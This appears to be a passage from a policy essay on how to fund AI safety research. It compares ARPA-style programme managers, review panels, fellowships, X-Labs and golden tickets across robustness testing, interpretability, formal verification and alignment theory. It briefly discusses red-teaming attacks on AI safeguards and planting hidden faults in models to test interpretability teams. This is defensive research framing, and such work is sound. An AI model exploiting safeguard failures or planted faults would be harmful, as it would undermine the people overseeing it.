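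The condition about young technology refers to the "S-curve", a graph of a technology's performance against the effort people have put into it. The curve starts nearly flat, climbs steeply, then flattens again once most of the easy improvements are gone. Azoulay and colleagues place the ARPA model near the beginning, when the technology exists but few people have worked on it. Basic research with no use in mind comes before this stage, and improving an established product comes after it.

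Comparing drugs with energy shows the third condition most clearly. A start-up with a promising drug can take it through early trials and then sell itself to a larger firm, but a start-up with a new battery may need a lot of capital to build a demonstration and has to compete with established suppliers as soon as it enters the market. The ARPA model is more useful in energy because good inventions there can stall before they reach customers.

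But a weak market also means that there may be no buyer when the programme ends. In *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, a former technology executive asks what could replace military purchasing for ARPA agencies outside defence, and gives the example of the government's promise to buy mRNA vaccines. DARPA helped to develop the vaccines, and the US government later committed to buying hundreds of millions of doses. Governments could make a similar promise to buy AI systems that pass a demanding independent safety test, though somebody would first have to design the test.

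Manso argues that exploration requires freedom and patience, which seems to count against the ARPA model because ARPA agencies take freedom away from researchers. Azoulay and colleagues reply that the programme manager does the exploring instead. The manager chooses the goal, backs several routes to it and can accept that most of them will fail. This is a good answer as long as the manager knows which goals are worth exploring. In AI safety, that depends on how far experts agree about what is promising and on whether the goal will still matter when the work is done.

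### Four kinds of AI safety research

In robustness testing, researchers attack an AI system or put it in unfamiliar situations to find out when its safeguards fail. They can set honest milestones for the first year. If 300 independent attempts at one kind of attack all fail, the funder can be about 95% confident that such attacks work less than 1% of the time. An attack that worked 1% of the time would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of failing 300 times in a row. This result does not cover attacks that nobody thought of, so a good programme also pays outsiders to invent new ones.

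Experts can settle many arguments about robustness by repeating the attack. They disagree more about whether a system that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. Faster AI progress could make a defence obsolete when the next model comes out, though a good method of generating attacks should last longer. AI companies already have commercial reasons to look for failures that would embarrass them. Public and charitable money is most useful for testers who do not depend on those companies, and for dangers that customers would not notice. Because results arrive quickly, a badly chosen project wastes little money, so it does not matter much whether a manager or a panel chose it.

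Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal workings, is young and has a lot of room to improve. Progress is hard to measure because a team can always produce more explanations, and a convincing one may be false. A funder could train a model with a hidden fault and see which teams find it without being told what it is. This would be a fair test after one year, although teams might become good at finding planted faults without getting much better at finding natural ones.

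The experts also want different things from interpretability. Some want a full account of the mechanisms behind a decision, while others would settle for a tool that warns people when something has gone wrong. DARPA put both aims into AI Forge. A single manager with firm views could cut off one line of work, and a panel might fund only methods that no reviewer objected to. Explanations of one model may also fail on its successors, as DARPA found in its Explainable AI programme when the field moved on to agents. General findings about how trained networks store information are more likely to last.

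Formal verification has the clearest milestones of the four, because a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. A manager can ask a team to verify a small component in the first year and a larger one in the second. Experts agree on whether a proof is valid, but they disagree about how much of what people mean by "safe" can be written as a specification. The ARPA model is therefore well suited to verifying the ordinary software around an AI system, but much less suited to verifying the system's aims.

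It is also the kind of work that faster AI progress seems most likely to overtake, which is why ARIA redirected its programme in November 2025. A two-year plan to write proofs by hand could be out of date before it finished, so it helps to have a manager who can change a team's targets halfway through. People will still have to decide what the controller of a power grid must never do, even if AI writes the proofs.

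Alignment theorists usually cannot promise a theorem within a year. A realistic milestone might be a sharper question, a counterexample or an explanation of why an approach failed, and only another expert could judge its value. Theory therefore lacks measurable sub-goals. Much of it also comes before the S-curve starts, because there is no technology yet to improve. It does meet the condition about markets, since theorems about future AI systems have few customers.

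Experts probably disagree most about conceptual and theoretical work. Coefficient set a high bar for conceptual work, while AISI sought neglected theory, and both had sensible reasons. Faster AI progress could hurt theorists, because a theory about one training method loses much of its value if developers abandon the method, and an AI system may soon prove in a day what a person has been trying to prove for a year. It could also help them, because a theorist who has found the right question can give the proof to the AI system and start on the next question, if her grant allows it.

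Dalrymple's theory projects at ARIA show that a programme manager can coordinate theorists when someone already has a design that their work can support, but in much of alignment theory, researchers are still looking for such a design.

The following matches are judgements based on the cases, because nobody has funded the same kind of AI safety research both ways and compared the results.

| Kind of work | Who should select | How to control it | How long to fund it |
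|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness testing | A programme manager, mainly for speed | Frequent tests with outside attackers | About a year, with quick renewal |
| Interpretability | Several managers or funders with different views | Shared blind tests every year, with no automatic cuts | Three to five years |
| Formal verification | A programme manager | Milestones that change with what AI systems can prove | One to three years, in stages |
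| Alignment theory | Several independent judges, any of whom can back an unusual idea | Regular conversations with another expert, and no required result | Five years or more, for the person and not the project |

It is least clear which funding model suits interpretability. If researchers agreed on how to measure a good explanation, the work would start to resemble speech recognition in the 1980s, and a single manager could run it. Until then, a manager who chose a measure might push every team towards the same mistake.

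### The trouble with relying on one expert

Programme managers can move quickly and back contested ideas. Both matter in AI safety, where a research question may change while a panel is still reading proposals. But funders with the freedom to back contested ideas don't always use it, as Coefficient's caution about conceptual work shows.

There may also be too few suitable people. Each manager handled about $19 million a year at ARPA-E when the National Academies studied the agency, and about $30 million at DARPA in 2018. Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. At those ratios it would need between 33 and 54 managers, and roughly 8 to 13 new ones every year if each stayed for four years. They would have to know the research well enough to steer it, and most would have to stop doing research themselves.

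ARPA agencies make the job more attractive by hiring outside the normal civil service rules, which lets them hire quickly and pay more. Azoulay and colleagues add that many former managers have gone on to senior posts. An AI safety funder could also hire quickly and pay more, but it would be competing with AI companies for the same people.

Panels need much less of each expert's time than a programme manager's job does. If three people each spent half a day on each of the Alignment Project's 101 full proposals, the round would take about 150 working days. Based on the NIH experiments, modest reliability would take 12 reviewers per proposal, or about 600 days. That is still less than one manager's full term, and funders can divide the work among dozens of people who keep their research jobs.

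Good managers also need an agency that lets them work independently. A lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology writes in the same Issues in Science and Technology discussion that HSARPA, the ARPA agency for US homeland security, started with a strong staff of former DARPA managers, but its parent department never let it operate independently. The lecturer thinks philanthropists may face fewer such restraints and points to Wellcome Leap, a health funder that two former DARPA leaders run with money from a British charity. Philanthropists can also fund researchers abroad more easily than governments can, which is useful in a field as small and scattered as AI safety.

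Short terms for programme managers may do less harm in AI safety than in energy. A manager who left research four years ago might be an expert in a kind of AI that is no longer built, so replacing managers regularly keeps the funder's knowledge up to date. But a manager may leave in the middle of a long project and be replaced by someone who does not believe in it. IPTO and ARIA avoided this by choosing successors who already did.

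Personal ties are harder to avoid. Consider a hypothetical field with 30 serious research groups, six of which have employed a manager or worked closely with her. If ten of the 30 apply to her programme at random, two of them will have such a tie on average, and there is only about a 7% chance that none will. ARPA-E requires a manager with a conflict to pass the proposal to a colleague, but in AI safety the colleague may have ties too, or may not understand the work.

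Ties can also affect what researchers are willing to tell a manager. Azoulay and colleagues point out that programme managers rely on people sharing unpublished ideas, and that an agency can lose its reputation by handling those ideas carelessly. A researcher may hesitate to describe her best idea to someone who could be working for a rival laboratory in three years. It would help to publish each manager's ties and the reasons for each award. It would also help to require approval from a second expert with no connection to the applicant, though this would add a few days.

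A bigger risk is that one person's mistaken view shapes every project in a programme. Take ten projects that all rest on the same theory of what makes AI dangerous. Give the theory a 50% chance of being right, and each project a 20% chance of success if it is and no chance if it isn't. The programme will average one success, but the chance that it produces none is:

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 55%

Ten projects based on ten independent theories would also average one success, but their chance of producing none would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A funder could get most of this benefit with five managers who think independently and choose two projects each, which would give about a 37% chance of no success. The calculation leaves out the main advantage of a shared theory, which is that projects can build on one another, as they did in HACMS.

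Panels are less likely to make one big mistake, but Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader argue in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that averaging their scores works against novel ideas. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024) suggested that funders look for proposals whose scores vary widely, because some may contain an idea worth the risk.

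That advice is useful for finding proposals to read again, but not for choosing which to fund. With three reviewers, a wide spread of scores may only mean that one of them was strict. Someone has to find out why the reviewers disagreed, and a panel that reports only an average doesn't give anyone that job.

### Research that needs a decade

Some alignment theory may take ten years, and many people in the field expect very powerful AI sooner. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards AI systems that can do AI research without people, but they are less sure how much that would speed up AI in general or how dangerous it would be. A funder therefore has to choose without knowing how much time there is.

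To get a rough idea of what is at stake, assume that research is useful only if it finishes before powerful AI arrives, and that the chance of arrival is the same every year.

| Yearly chance that powerful AI arrives | Two-year project finishes in time | Ten-year project finishes in time | How much more valuable the longer project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 2.3 times |
| 25% | 56% | 6% | 10 times |

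At a yearly chance of 10%, a ten-year theory project needs to be only a little over twice as valuable as a two-year project to be worth starting, if both cost the same. Supporters of high-risk research should find that easy to accept. At 25%, the longer project has to be ten times as valuable, which makes the case for it much weaker.

But AI systems may also shorten the research. If they made the theorists three times as fast from the third year, a ten-year project would take less than five. Its chance of finishing in time at the 25% rate would rise from 6% to 26%, and it would need to be only about twice as valuable as the short project. The speed-up helps only if the theorists have spent the first two years on a good question. A funder that waited for AI systems to do everything would have few experienced people to ask the questions or notice a wrong answer.

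Fist and colleagues want policies that have little downside if their worries about automated research turn out to be mistaken. Funding people for a long time without fixing their projects comes close to meeting that standard. A researcher with a five-year appointment can turn to something urgent if forecast timelines shorten, or carry on if they lengthen. A five-year project with fixed deliverables lacks that flexibility, which was part of the trouble with the Human Brain Project. A good programme manager could also redirect the work, but the researcher will often be the first to notice that her question no longer matters.

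### Hybrids tried or proposed by 2026

The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) also recommends expanding long grants to outstanding scientists, modelled on NIH's Pioneer Award. It calls for more ARPA agencies and for schemes that let scientists pass funding on to others. But the report is a policy statement and offers little new evidence about which of these approaches works best.

In AI safety, fellowships would suit theorists best, since salary is their main expense. But funders that back individuals usually judge them by their track records, which would favour established researchers over the mathematicians and economists AISI was trying to attract. A one-year grant could let newcomers show what they can do before they compete for a long one.

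The Pentagon already runs a programme in which the funder chooses the topics, experts select the teams and funding lasts for years. According to Executive Gov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*, three military research offices asked for basic research in areas they considered strategically important. Expert reviewers read 451 short papers, asked 74 teams for full proposals and chose 20. Each team gets about $7.5 million over five years, as long as its research makes progress and Congress provides the money. AI Forge could fund its slower challenges the same way and still choose the questions itself.

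Some reformers would stop funding projects altogether. In *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*, Reinhardt (2022) proposed that the NSF spend $100 million a year for ten years on independent research organisations that had already attracted donors. An outside board would grade each organisation every year. An F, or three Ds in a row, would end the funding. An organisation could earn $50 million a year indefinitely by getting two As in five years or a single A+, which Reinhardt would reserve for work of Nobel quality.

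The organisations would be free to change direction as they learned, which is attractive for research as unpredictable as AI safety. But a yearly grade could bring back the short-term pressure that Reinhardt wants to remove. An organisation with two Ds would be foolish to start work that might look bad for another year. Reinhardt's evidence that private research is more efficient is also selective. He compares SpaceX with NASA, and fast private COVID-19 grants with the NIH's, but does not look for cases where private research did worse.

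In May 2026, the NSF announced its own version, X-Labs, with $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. A team can first receive up to $1.5 million for planning and then up to $50 million a year (Smith, 2026, *NSF Unveils $1.5B X-Labs Program to Accelerate Breakthrough Science, Quantum Innovation*). Teams control their own hiring, partnerships and spending, and the NSF expects them to make decisions in days. If each lab received $50 million a year for five years, the budget would pay for six labs.

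Unlike Reinhardt's plan, X-Labs ties funding to milestones. Teams run themselves but must produce agreed results, so the programme suits work with a definite technical goal and would be a poor fit for theorists who are still looking for the right question. An X-Lab could, for example, build verified software for containing AI agents, or shared tools and computing for interpretability researchers. But none of the five topics NSF chose for 2026 is AI safety. The nearest is AI for physical systems.

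Another concern is that X-Labs comes as the NSF is making fewer ordinary grants. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough‘* (2026) reports that the agency made about 8,800 new research grants in the 2025 financial year, down from 11,000 the year before, and has cancelled or suspended roughly 1,400 since early 2025. New kinds of funding are most valuable when they add to ordinary grants. If they replace them, a researcher whose idea fits none of the chosen topics has fewer places to seek funding.

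A smaller reform keeps the panel but gives each reviewer a "golden ticket", which guarantees funding for one proposal whatever the other reviewers think. Denmark's Villum Foundation has used tickets since 2017. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* explains that Villum's reviewers work independently and do not know who the applicants are. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation uses a similar system in some calls, according to EUI Library's *Wildcard in the review panel* (2025).

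Science|Business reports that a sizable proportion of Villum's successful projects would not have won under a committee that had to reach consensus. That shows the tickets changed which projects won, but not that the new winners were better. Tickets answer one of the main objections to programme managers, that one person can misdirect the whole fund, because they divide discretion among many people. But they are easier to abuse than an ordinary vote, because a reviewer who wants to help a friend doesn't have to persuade anyone else. Hiding applicants' names may not prevent this in a field where people recognise one another's ideas. Funders should at least publish who used each ticket and why.

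The stage at which reviewers can use their tickets also matters. Because AISI turned down most applicants to the Alignment Project at the first stage, a ticket at the final stage would probably have come too late for most unusual ideas. If 12 people had read the short forms and each could have sent one rejected idea to full review, AISI would have had at most 12 more proposals to assess.

The NSF has been planning a trial of golden tickets since at least early 2023. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads the directorate that now runs X-Labs, told Science|Business that the trial should start with research close to the market, because judging the results in basic science could take 15 to 20 years. He also thought reviewers might use their tickets on proposals that would have been funded anyway. rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding* says a trial has begun in partnership with the Institute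 for Progress, a think tank, but that the results may not become public. But in October 2026, the NSF announced a new office to study funding methods and promised to share its findings.

AI safety funders could run their own trial without waiting 20 years. In robustness testing, they would know within a year or two whether projects chosen by ticket had found more serious faults than the others. They would have to be careful about applying the result to alignment theory, where an unusual project favoured by a reviewer might look like a failure for much longer.
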